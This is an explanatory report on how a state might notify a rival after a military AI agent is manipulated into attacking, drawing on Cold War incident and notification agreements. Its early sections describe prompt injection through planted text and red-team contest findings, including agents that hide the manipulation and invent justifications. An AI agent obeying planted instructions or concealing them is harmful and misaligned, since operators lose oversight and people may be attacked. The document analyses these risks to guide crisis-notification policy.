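# Notifying a rival state when a military AI agent may have been manipulated into an attack

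## What is an adversary-induced AI action, and who would have to be told?

An adversary-induced action is a harmful action that an AI agent takes because someone hostile to its operator supplied or altered its input. If a military's agent harms another state this way, that state has no obvious way of knowing that the operator's government did not order the attack, and it may retaliate. The operator's government then has to explain what happened, though it may not understand this itself. Since the Cold War, rival governments have used telephone lines and written agreements to deal with accidents between their forces, and the United States and China agreed on a further channel in September 2026.

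An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, weapons or networks, with limited human direction at each step. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent looks something up, acts on what it finds, checks the result and acts again. Consumers use agents to book tickets and schedule meetings (Biddle, 2026, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*). Agents often run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. They save work because nobody has to approve each step, but this also means that anything an agent reads or senses can change what it does before a person notices.

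Prompt injection is text or data placed where an AI agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter whose AI system scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The applicant doesn't need access to the system, because it will read the CV anyway.

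Jamming and spoofing are older than planted text and act on signals. Jamming drowns out a navigation or radio signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. A crew can usually tell that its ship is being jammed because the ship's position disappears from the screen, whereas spoofing leaves a false position there. Spoofing can mislead a human captain just as well as a machine. With planted text, an AI agent might carry out an order that an unknown person put in the middle of a weather report, but a human officer would not.

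All of these can produce an adversary-induced action. An intruder who breaks into a vessel's controls and fires its gun directly does not produce one, because the agent plays no part in the decision, though the people fired on could hardly tell the difference.

### One shot, four explanations

Suppose State A and State B are rivals but not at war. State A runs an uncrewed patrol vessel whose AI agent controls navigation, sensors and a gun. The vessel fires on a ship of State B. State A's operators did not expect this, and they suspect that someone planted input for the agent to read. State A is then the notifying state, whose agent did the harm and which sends the notice, and State B is the receiving state.

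State B's government will want to know why the vessel fired, and there are four candidate explanations:

- State A ordered it. Someone in the chain of command told the vessel to fire, or gave it rules under which it was supposed to fire on a ship like this one.
- The agent malfunctioned. Nobody interfered with it, and it misclassified the ship or pursued its task in a way that its designers had not foreseen.
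- An operator made a mistake. A person loaded the wrong patrol area, say, or left the gun enabled after an exercise.
- Someone manipulated the agent through its input.

With any of the last three explanations, State A can say "we did not mean it". Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagines an American autonomous system malfunctioning in the South China Sea, or losing contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wanting to tell China's armed forces that whatever the system is doing is unintended. But the three explanations differ in what may happen next. An operator's mistake may be over once somebody corrects the setting. A malfunction could recur on every vessel that runs the same software. Manipulation means that a hostile party is still at large and may try again within the hour, possibly against State B's own agents. State B would want to know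 which it is dealing with before deciding how far to keep its ships from State A's.

State B cannot tell from the attack itself which of the four explanations is true. Its radar, its cameras and the damage to its ship can establish where the vessel was, when it fired and what weapon it used, but those facts could be the same under all four. State A holds the evidence that would distinguish them, in its orders, its software settings and its record of what the agent read. State A also has a motive to deny ordering the attack whether or not it did, so its denial alone is weak evidence.

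States had trouble telling accidents from intended attacks long before AI, but Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that AI makes this harder. The same general-purpose model can summarise reports or select targets, so a state's possession of the model is little evidence of how it means to use it. They add that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing. Disclosure is a partial remedy in their view, because a state's claim of malfunction is more believable if it disclosed the weakness that caused the incident beforehand.

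State A may honestly not know which category the attack belongs to, partly because the categories overlap. Planted text works only because the model has a weakness, which an engineer might reasonably call a malfunction, and the text may have reached the agent only because an operator connected the vessel to an untrustworthy source. An investigator could find manipulation, malfunction and operator error in the same incident and have to decide which to put in the notice. In the first minutes, the capital also cannot rule out an order, because a local commander may have given one and not yet reported it.

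Another reason is that a manipulated agent's own report may show no sign of the manipulation. In a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), attackers tried to make an agent do something harmful, and in most scenarios they also had to keep any clue of this out of the agent's final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers warn that a compromised model may even make up a plausible reason for what it did. Most systems keep a log of the agent's actions, but the logs are so long and complex that people struggle to find the manipulation in them. State A's operators could therefore receive a report that makes the shot look justified. Even if they find planted text, they still have to work out who was behind it, which is the separate problem of attribution. It might have been a third state, a private group or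 somebody in State B.

### Do militaries use such agents, and can outsiders manipulate them?

The answer to the first question is clearest for computer networks. In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up a task force to build AI agents for jobs that human analysts do. The details come from Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), an article on the news site DefenseScoop. The task force trained the agents in a closed test environment and then let them work inside the Army's part of the Pentagon's network, where human operators check what they do. Eubank said that so far none had strayed, and he described a plan to reduce the guardrails step by step.

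The same command is developing agents for attack. Biddle obtained documents on a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through an adversary's computer systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets there, which could mean disabling or deleting them. The programme was still in development in October 2026.

Agents are also moving closer to weapons. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool whose output goes to a human commander. Shoker and colleagues mentioned reports of autonomous weapons in Ukraine as early as 2024, though an autonomous weapon need not have a language-model agent on board. An armed vessel fully controlled by such an agent goes a step beyond the American programmes described here, but the step does not seem large.

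The evidence on manipulation is plentiful but comes from civilian systems. David C explains that language models are vulnerable because they do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. A model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what should follow. Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to favour its operator's instructions or by marking outside material as untrusted, but David C doubts that these measures will ever eliminate it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, likewise wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported.

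Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models. Every model gave way at least some of the time, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. They found that successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so even a low success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, a 0.5% chance per attempt gives an attacker even odds of at least one success after about 140 tries.

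That calculation is crude and probably overstates the attacker's chances. Participants could see the agent's whole prior conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not a forecast of how often they happen in the world. A real attacker would first have to find out what the vessel reads. Failed attempts can also give an attacker away, as David C notes, if somebody is watching for them.

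Models have become harder to fool since then. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, recorded no successful attacks on its Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios, according to The Decoder, though that result applies to Anthropic's own software. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts still got through 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for an earlier model. Resistance also varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists break rates of 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt for 24 models in a November 2026 contest. Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules, so the figures do not measure prompt injection alone. AI companies evidently do not consider the problem solved, since Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI offered $300,000 in prizes for new prompt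 injections in the autumn of 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

None of these tests involved a military system. A navy can cut its vessel off from the open internet and limit what the agent reads, which removes many of the routes the contestants used. But a patrol vessel still has to take in radio traffic, navigation signals and the appearance of other ships, and a hostile state can influence all of them. A hostile state also has more time and money than a contestant.

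### Who would need telling, and by what line

State A would have to tell State B first, because State B is the one that might retaliate. State B needs to hear quickly that State A did not order the attack, and what State A is doing to prevent another one.

State A's allies need to know because they may have promised to defend State A if State B retaliates. They may also operate the same type of vessel or use the same software, in which case the planted input could work on their systems too.

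The model's supplier is a less traditional addition to the list. Private companies build most of the leading models, and armed forces buy access to them. ChatGPT and Grok, for example, joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The supplier may be the only party with the expertise to judge whether the agent's behaviour fits a known weakness, and it may have to warn other customers. State A will still hesitate to tell it, because the evidence is likely to include secret details of the patrol.

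The public in both countries would also have to be told. If State B's sailors have filmed the attack, State A's government may have to make a public statement before it knows much, and that statement will be hard to take back in private.

Governments have three kinds of line for talking to a rival's government or forces, and people often use "hotline" loosely for all of them.

| | Who speaks | How fast | About what |
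|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Leaders, ministries or commanders | At once, at any hour, if the other side answers | Any crisis |
| Deconfliction line | Officers of two forces operating in the same area | Within minutes, and ideally before anything happens | Movements and positions, so that the forces do not hit each other |
| Notification channel | Named offices on each side | Within whatever time the agreement sets | Defined kinds of incident, in an agreed message format |

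Washington and Beijing have had a hotline since 1998, and they added a telephone link between their militaries in 2008, according to Ruhl. In the case of the patrol vessel, State A might want all three kinds of line. Its officers could use a deconfliction line to tell State B's ships to stay away from the vessel and others of its type. Its head of government could use a hotline to say that there was no order to fire. A notification channel is better than either of these for sending software versions, times to the second and corrections as State A learns more, because both sides have agreed in advance which office sends the message, which office receives it and what it has to contain.

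A notification channel is a confidence-building measure, a step short of arms control that makes a rival's conduct more predictable. Such measures include exchanges of information, advance warnings and agreed procedures, and they don't limit either side's weapons. Some have proved durable. Shoker and colleagues point out that Russia kept sharing information about its missile launches with the United States during its invasion of Ukraine, through risk reduction centres that carry on a Cold War data exchange. These measures are also easy to agree on, because they usually have no legal force and require little trust at the outset. But this also means a state can drop one whenever it wants to protest, which is most likely just after someone has fired on one of its ships.

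## How did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement work?

The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union survived several quarrels in which one side could have dropped it in protest. Delegations from the two navies kept meeting under it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 and after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The agreement is a close precedent for the patrol vessel that fires on State B's ship, because it dealt with dangerous behavior between warships and aircraft at short range, where a crew had to guess whether it was under attack.

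### Shadowing, shouldering and an offer to talk

The Soviet navy built up its fleet after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the naval historian David Winkler attributed the collisions and unsafe flights of the following years to that build-up. Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* lists some 250 adversarial encounters, according to a review by Bogart.

Some of these incidents were deliberate. Ships bumped each other, which sailors call shouldering, and aircraft flew low over ships or made mock attack runs at them. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes two of the worst cases. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker after it moved to stop them from disrupting flight operations on an American aircraft carrier. In May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber that had already made several close passes of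 the carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew. If the bomber had hit the carrier, nobody aboard could have known at first whether the pilot had misjudged the height or carried out an order.

Washington had already proposed talks in March of that year, two months before the crash. Moscow took until November 1970 to accept, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the delegations met in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington in May 1972. John Warner, then under secretary of the US Navy, led the American side. Each session lasted only nine days. In *Incidents‐at‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith attributes this speed to naval staffs keeping the discussion practical and away from politics. Warner, by now secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit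 with Leonid Brezhnev in Moscow. Naval officers also managed the agreement afterwards, which the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) counts among the reasons for its success.

### What the articles require

Article II requires captains to obey both the letter and the spirit of the international rules for preventing collisions. Those rules say which ship must give way and what lights and signals each must show. However, they were written for ships trying to avoid each other, and a captain shadowing a rival carrier wants to stay near it.

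Article III therefore covers what the ordinary rules leave out. Ships operating near each other must stay "well clear" to avoid the risk of collision. They must not get in the way of the other side's formations, or of a ship that is launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Ships may carry out surveillance, but they must keep a safe distance and not embarrass or endanger the ship they are watching. The article also bans simulated attacks. Crews may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, throw objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). The ban on aiming makes sense because a gun crew preparing to fire looks the same from the other deck as one that is practising.

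Article IV applies similar rules to aircraft. Pilots must approach the other side's ships and aircraft with great caution and may not simulate attacks on them, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects nearby. Under Article V, ships signal when they are about to launch or land aircraft, and aircraft show navigation lights in the dark.

Article VI requires notice of planned activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, normally three to five days ahead. The notice goes out in the ordinary radio warnings to mariners and airmen, so that fishing boats and airliners receive it too. Ships must also use recognised signals to tell each other what they are doing. The two navies agreed on some codes of their own, including one that means a ship is doing oceanographic work.

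The next article requires each navy to give the other "appropriate information" about collisions, incidents that cause damage and other incidents between their ships and aircraft. The US Navy gives its information to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, the officer who represents the Soviet navy at the embassy, and the Soviet navy gives its information to the American naval attaché in Moscow. A complaint can therefore go from one naval officer to another without passing through a foreign minister.

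Article IX calls for a review meeting within a year of signature and every year after that, or more often if the parties wish. The agreement also created a committee to study whether fixed minimum distances would work in practice, because the term "well clear" leaves the distance to the captain's judgement.

The early meetings produced one addition, a protocol of May 1973 in which each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries, including the United States, that signed agreements of this kind with Moscow. Their wording is nearly the same as the American text, but the paper notes that most of the later ones also ban using lasers in ways that could injure a crew or damage equipment, so the model could evidently cover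 a new technology without much redrafting.

These articles deal almost entirely with conduct that another crew could see. They do not require either side to explain why a ship acted as it did, and they give neither side a right to inspect anything.

### One complaint, from the Barents Sea to Moscow

In the spring of 1980, the US Navy sent USS Harlan County, a tank landing ship, to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The harassment that followed did not involve a collision, but it illustrates each stage of the procedure. Winkler (2022) describes the incident in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

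By the American count, Soviet ships and aircraft broke the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin, as the agreement prescribes. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April, so the protest seems to have had little immediate effect.

The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it, and on 29 April one of his vice admirals asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan four months earlier, and Pentagon officials had already been considering a postponement or a move to a neutral city such as Vienna. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviet side could call a postponement a breach and demand to renegotiate the whole agreement. He also argued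 that the review was the place to seek redress, so a navy with a complaint had more reason to attend. Cifrino prevailed, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow, discussing the Harlan County. The delegation turned down the lavish social programme outside the capital, which upset the Soviet officers, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The meeting took place about a month after the first alleged violation, partly by luck. If the harassment had begun in June, the next regular review would have been eleven months away.

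The attaché channel worked faster in 1983. After the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island, Soviet ships interfered with American and Japanese vessels trying to recover the remains. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the United States protested by the agreed method and that, in the words of the Pacific Fleet's commander, the Soviets "cut it out". At the following year's review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviets open about their conduct and anxious to save the agreement. The protest worked because Soviet commanders knew what their ships were doing and could order them to stop.

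Trust between the delegations had much to do with this. Before the first review, in 1973, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegates to show no interest in secrets, to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right and to be completely honest. The instruction about secrets mattered because each side was going to describe how its ships had behaved, and would have held back if it thought the other had come to collect intelligence.

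### What each navy could prove

The agreement does not define the "appropriate information" that the navies owe each other, so each navy can decide how much evidence to attach to a complaint. The best clue to current American practice is the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), an order to the fleet. "Visual information" is the military's term for photographs and video. When an encounter with Russian ships or aircraft leads to a visual information report, the fleet's regional commands must also judge whether the encounter broke the 1972 agreement. They must report violations within 15 days and should also report doubtful cases. This is one navy's practice fifty years later, so it is only a rough guide to what the delegations presented to each other in the 1970s.

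Each side could check the other's evidence against its own records, because both had ships at the scene. Suppose an American delegate complains that a Soviet destroyer crossed a carrier's bow at a certain time and place. The Soviet delegation can look up the destroyer's position, course and speed in the ship's log and ask its captain. Any photographs from the American ship may show how close the destroyer came and where its guns pointed, which the log may leave out. Neither side has to rely entirely on the other's account. They can still disagree about who should have given way, or whether a turn was meant to intimidate. The best evidence of intent would be the Soviet orders, which the Soviet navy would have been very unlikely to hand over.

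The American order also mentions a simulated attack from beyond visual range, which an operator might detect by radar but could not photograph.

### Did incidents become rarer?

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from one hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement's entry into force. The figure comes from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American rear admiral, and Pedrozo does not explain who counted the incidents or what qualified as one. Winkler also finds a substantial drop in the first decade, and John Lehman, secretary of the Navy under President Reagan, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s.

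A fall from one hundred to forty would be large, but it is hard to know how much of it the agreement caused. The navies depended on their own crews to report incidents, and crews don't report everything. The 2022 order exists because the US Navy had found that its people were underreporting encounters with the Russians. Reporting may also have changed after 1972. Captains might have reported more because they had a new form to fill in, or let borderline cases pass because they now had rules to follow.

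Relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving in the early 1970s, and the agreement was a product of that thaw, so captains might have behaved better even without it. If the hundred incidents came from an unusually bad year, their number would probably have fallen anyway.

Events in bad political years are better evidence that the agreement worked than the yearly totals are, because the thaw cannot explain them. In the Yom Kippur War of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them. Winkler describes the reviews of 1981 to 1983 as cordial, though relations between the governments were poor. Lehman said at a 1983 news conference that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting and it stopped. The Soviets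 complained about how American fighters closed in on their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman was not a neutral judge of the Navy's own programme, but it is easier to credit the agreement when one side drops a practice that both have discussed than when the yearly total changes.

Captain Edward Melanson, who served on several American delegations, thought that Soviet officers also valued the agreement because it set them apart from their country's other armed services and let them deal directly with the US Navy. Pedrozo likewise thinks it raised their standing at home. If so, the prestige of the meetings accounted for some of the good behaviour, and the same articles might work less well between less eager partners.

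### When captains broke the rules on purpose

In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron in the Black Sea, off Crimea. The American ships were in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, but the United States held that they had a right to pass. The agreement covers only waters outside the territorial sea, so whether it applied was debatable. Its rules could not have prevented the collisions anyway, because the Soviet captains knew how to stay clear and hit the ships over their governments' disagreement about who was allowed to be there.

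Later breaches involved aircraft more than ships. In April 2016, Russian Su-24 attack planes repeatedly flew past the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic Sea. They flew so close, one at an estimated 30 feet, that they left wakes in the water around the ship, according to an American official quoted in *Navy chief* (Stars and Stripes, 2016). Winkler, writing that spring, called the flights rare hiccups. Two months after the flights, the two countries' delegations met and reaffirmed the agreement, which can be read as either a sign of its resilience or an empty gesture.

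Rules for safe encounters have not made encounters rare. War on the Rocks' *Crowded Skies and Turbulent Seas* counts about 2,900 incidents between NATO and Russian forces from 2013 to 2020, with a three-year average that rose by more than 60% over the period. About 85% were intercepts, in which one side's aircraft fly up to meet the other's. The count is not comparable with the 1970s figure of forty a year, because it covers all of NATO and most intercepts need not break any rule.

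The meetings continued through most of this. The U.S. Navy announced consultations for May 2021, after the pandemic prevented them in 2020. The Navy issued its order on underreporting in March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and still gave the annual consultations as the reason for collecting the reports.

### What changes when an AI agent is steering

The rules on outward conduct carry over best to AI agents, and a later proposal for an Autonomous Incidents Agreement is modeled on the 1972 text. State B can see how near the patrol vessel comes and where its gun points, whether a captain or an AI agent is in control. If a rule forbids aiming at State B's ships, State B can complain about a breach without knowing anything about the software. State A can also build such a rule into the gun mounting, beyond the agent's reach, so that planted text cannot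 make the agent break it. "Well clear" is harder to build in because it requires seamanship. A fixed distance would suit a machine better and State B could check it by radar, although a harasser would then know exactly how close it may come.

Once the vessel has fired, the agreement is less useful. State A would owe State B information about the damage, but both sides already know that the vessel fired and want to know why. In 1972 a delegation could settle a complaint without answering that question, because it only needed the other navy to tell its captains to stop. State A could promise in good faith that its vessel will stop and still fail to keep that promise, because a manipulated agent could fire again after State A's admiral has apologised. Only withdrawing or disarming the vessel would make the promise reliable, and State A would have to do the same with any other vessels that read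 the same source.

Comparing records also works less well. State B's ship has its own log of the vessel's movements, just as a Soviet destroyer had of an American carrier's, but only State A has a record of what the agent read before it fired.

The 1972 rules on signals assume that someone on the bridge sees a flag or hears a radio call, understands it and answers. An uncrewed vessel may have nobody to do this, and if its link to shore has failed, no human may hear State B's captain. The agent could answer instead, but then State B's signals could change what it does, as could false signals from anyone pretending to be State B. A short list of fixed codes is safer than free conversation because the vessel's software can discard anything not on the list before it reaches the language model. This blocks instructions hidden in a message, though an impostor could still send a genuine code at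 the wrong moment.

State A could give three to five days' notice that armed uncrewed vessels will patrol a certain area, and State B could then keep its ships away or at least warn their captains. But State A might not want to reveal its patrols, and it cannot give notice of an action it does not know is coming.

The attaché line is too slow for the first message. In the Harlan County case, the protest covered a week of incidents, and the harassment went on for at least another week. The crews could put up with this because nobody had fired. After a shot, State B's captain may fire back within minutes, so State A would need to reach a duty officer in State B at any hour. The attaché could deliver the photographs and logs later.

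## What have rivals promised to tell each other after an accident, and by what line?

On 30 September 1971, eight months before they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of accidents with nuclear weapons. They agreed to send these urgent messages over the hotline between their capitals rather than through naval attachés. A 1986 international convention listed what an accident notice must contain, and a 1989 US-Soviet agreement dealt with interference in military communications. All of these predate AI agents, but State A could borrow much of their wording for a notice about its patrol vessel.

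### The 1971 duty to report an "unexplained" incident

The Accidents Measures Agreement came out of the first US-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles. Both governments worried that an accident or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war, so their delegations set up one working group on accidents and another on improving the hotline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*.

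Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" is useful because it means a government must report even if it doesn't yet know whether the cause was a malfunction, a mistake or a rogue officer. State A would face the same uncertainty in the first minutes after its vessel fired.

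The same article requires the weapon's owner to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. If State A recalled its patrol vessel under a similar rule, State B could watch it leave.

Article 3 is the closest early parallel to a rule for reporting a manipulated AI agent. It requires immediate notice if a missile warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". A radar that shows nonexistent missiles and an agent that reads a planted order have both received false input. The threshold for reporting is low because signs of interference are enough, and the notice doesn't have to name a culprit.

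A missile warning, however, goes to people, who can doubt it and call the other side before they act, whereas an armed AI agent may fire before anyone notices the interference. Article 3 also applies only where the interference could create a risk of nuclear war, so most incidents with a patrol vessel would fall outside it. And the government that sends such a notice may suspect that the recipient did the interfering. If it is right, the recipient would learn from the notice that the interference worked.

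Article 5 lets each side inform the other or ask it for information after other unexplained nuclear incidents. The right to ask matters because State B may see something odd before State A does. The two governments are to use the hotline for urgent messages "in situations requiring prompt clarification", as the Federation of American Scientists quotes the agreement. But the agreement doesn't specify what a notice must contain or give the receiver a way to check it.

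### What a notice must contain under the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not publicly announce the accident until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) at a special session in late September. The convention entered into force on 27 October, thirty days after the first three states had agreed to be bound by it.

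The duty arises when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and endanger people in another state. The notifying state must report the accident "forthwith", giving its nature, time and place. It can notify the states that may be affected directly or through the IAEA, which must pass the notice on to them at once. The notifying state must then provide fuller information "promptly".

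Article 5 of the convention lists what that information must include:

- the time, exact location and nature of the accident, and the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the general characteristics of the release, such as its quantity and composition
- the weather and water conditions that other states need for forecasting its spread
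- the results of environmental monitoring
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- the predicted behaviour of the release over time

The state has to send only the data "then available" to it, and must supplement them at suitable intervals. This is sensible for a notice that a government writes before it knows much. State A most needs the phrase "assumed or established cause". If it labelled manipulation the "assumed" cause two hours after the shot, it could change the cause to malfunction a week later without having lied.

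The receiving state can also check much of the list without trusting the sender. Sweden had its own radiation monitors and weather records, so it could compare the reported time and size of a release with what arrived. A government that understated the release would risk being caught within days. The cause is harder to check from abroad because the evidence is inside the plant. State B would have the same problem checking the cause given in a notice about the vessel.

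The convention's main duty to notify has a large gap, which in practice is accidents with nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report these accidents but do not have to.

### Interference with command networks, 1989

The top military officers of the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1989) in Moscow. It covers four kinds of peacetime activity by ordinary forces: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side in areas that both have designated for special caution, and interfering with command and control networks.

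The agreement's definition of interference covers actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry the signals and information a military uses to control its people and equipment. Jamming the link between State A's vessel and its operators plainly qualifies. Planted text is a harder case because the network delivers it like any other message. State A's lawyers could argue that planted text limits the control network if it makes an agent ignore its real orders, and State B's lawyers could reply that every signal got through. The agreement also applies only to forces operating near each other, so it would not cover someone who planted the text from another continent.

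Under Article VI, officers who detect dangerous interference and believe that the other side's nearby forces are causing it "may inform" their officers. If the recipients establish that they are the cause, they must act quickly to stop it. An annex provides radio frequencies for the call and set phrases for crews without a common language. The phrase about interference comes with an instruction for the recipient to investigate the circumstances and, as appropriate, end whatever may be causing the interference.

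This procedure works very well for accidental interference. If a destroyer's transmitter is drowning out a neighbour's radio, the destroyer's captain can switch the transmitter off and ask whether the problem has gone away. Both crews then know whether the transmitter was the cause, without having to trust each other. The procedure is much weaker against deliberate jamming, since a captain acting on orders can report that the investigation found nothing. If a third party is responsible, the captain will honestly report the same thing, and the other side won't be able to tell the difference.

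The word "may" is also weaker than the rule on lasers, under which crews who think a laser is endangering them "shall immediately attempt" to make contact. The agreement gives no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that a commander who complains of interference reveals that it is having an effect.

The rules on straying into foreign territory are stricter and place a duty on the state whose territory is at risk. If its forces realise that the other side's ship or aircraft may be about to enter by mistake, they must keep trying to contact the crew, warn them and find out why they are acting as they are. This is a good model for an agent that somebody has spoofed off course, because State B might notice the vessel in its waters before State A does. It is less clear whether the text covers an uncrewed vessel, because it refers to unintentional actions by "personnel", and State A would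 have to argue that this includes operators ashore.

Under the agreement, the parties exchange information after an incident through the defence attachés in each capital and a joint military commission that meets yearly, much as in the 1972 naval agreement.

### Why the hotline carried text

The hotline is older than all these duties. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports by commercial telegraph. Ruhl quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) the following June.

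The *MoU on Establishment of US USSR Comm Link* (1963) provided for teleprinters, machines that send and print typed text, rather than the red telephone often shown in films. Its cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated, so the two governments exchanged teleprinters with English and Russian type. They also encoded the messages with tapes delivered through their embassies, which would have made it hard for an outsider to send a false message.

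The memorandum doesn't explain the choice of text. The usual explanation is that leaders talking through interpreters in a crisis could mishear each other, misread a tone of voice or answer too fast, while text gives them time to think and a record to consult. An American diplomat consulted that record on 10 June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Premier Alexei Kosygin had threatened to take "necessary actions", and Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was in the White House, checked the Russian original to make sure it included the words "including military".

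Sending a written message took much less time than translating and answering it. The source notes in the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show that a message from Kosygin left Moscow at 6:07 p.m. Washington time on 6 June and arrived at 6:10. President Johnson had it at 6:15, after a translator read it out in English, and the official translation was ready at 6:38. Johnson approved his reply at 7:45, but the operators did not transmit it until 8:23.

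The two sides had not agreed on a message format, and this caused a misunderstanding at the start. The American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the premier, and then addressed Johnson's first message to "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them, although Dobrynin guessed what had happened. Thompson described the episode to Nathaniel Davis of the National Security Council staff, who recorded it in a *Memorandum of Conversation* in November 1968.

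The governments also left open when the link should be used. In a working paper of December 1962, the United States proposed reserving it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal diplomacy, and saw no need to list the occasions in advance. The memorandum requires only that each side keep the link running and deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Under this text alone, a leader may use the link to explain an accident but is not required to.

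### The message about the USS Liberty

On 8 June 1967, the fourth day of the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. Gettys (1967) wrote in *Memorandum for the Record*, a summary from the Pentagon's command centre, that the first news of the attack arrived at 9:11 a.m. Washington time. Nobody there yet knew who had attacked.

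The Sixth Fleet's commander, Vice Admiral William Martin, ordered two aircraft carriers to launch eight armed attack planes with fighter cover. In *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)* (1967), he authorised the pilots to use force "including destruction as necessary to control the situation", but only to protect the Liberty. The Soviet Union backed Egypt, and Soviet submarines were watching the American fleet. Egypt was already accusing American pilots of fighting on Israel's side when these planes flew towards its coast.

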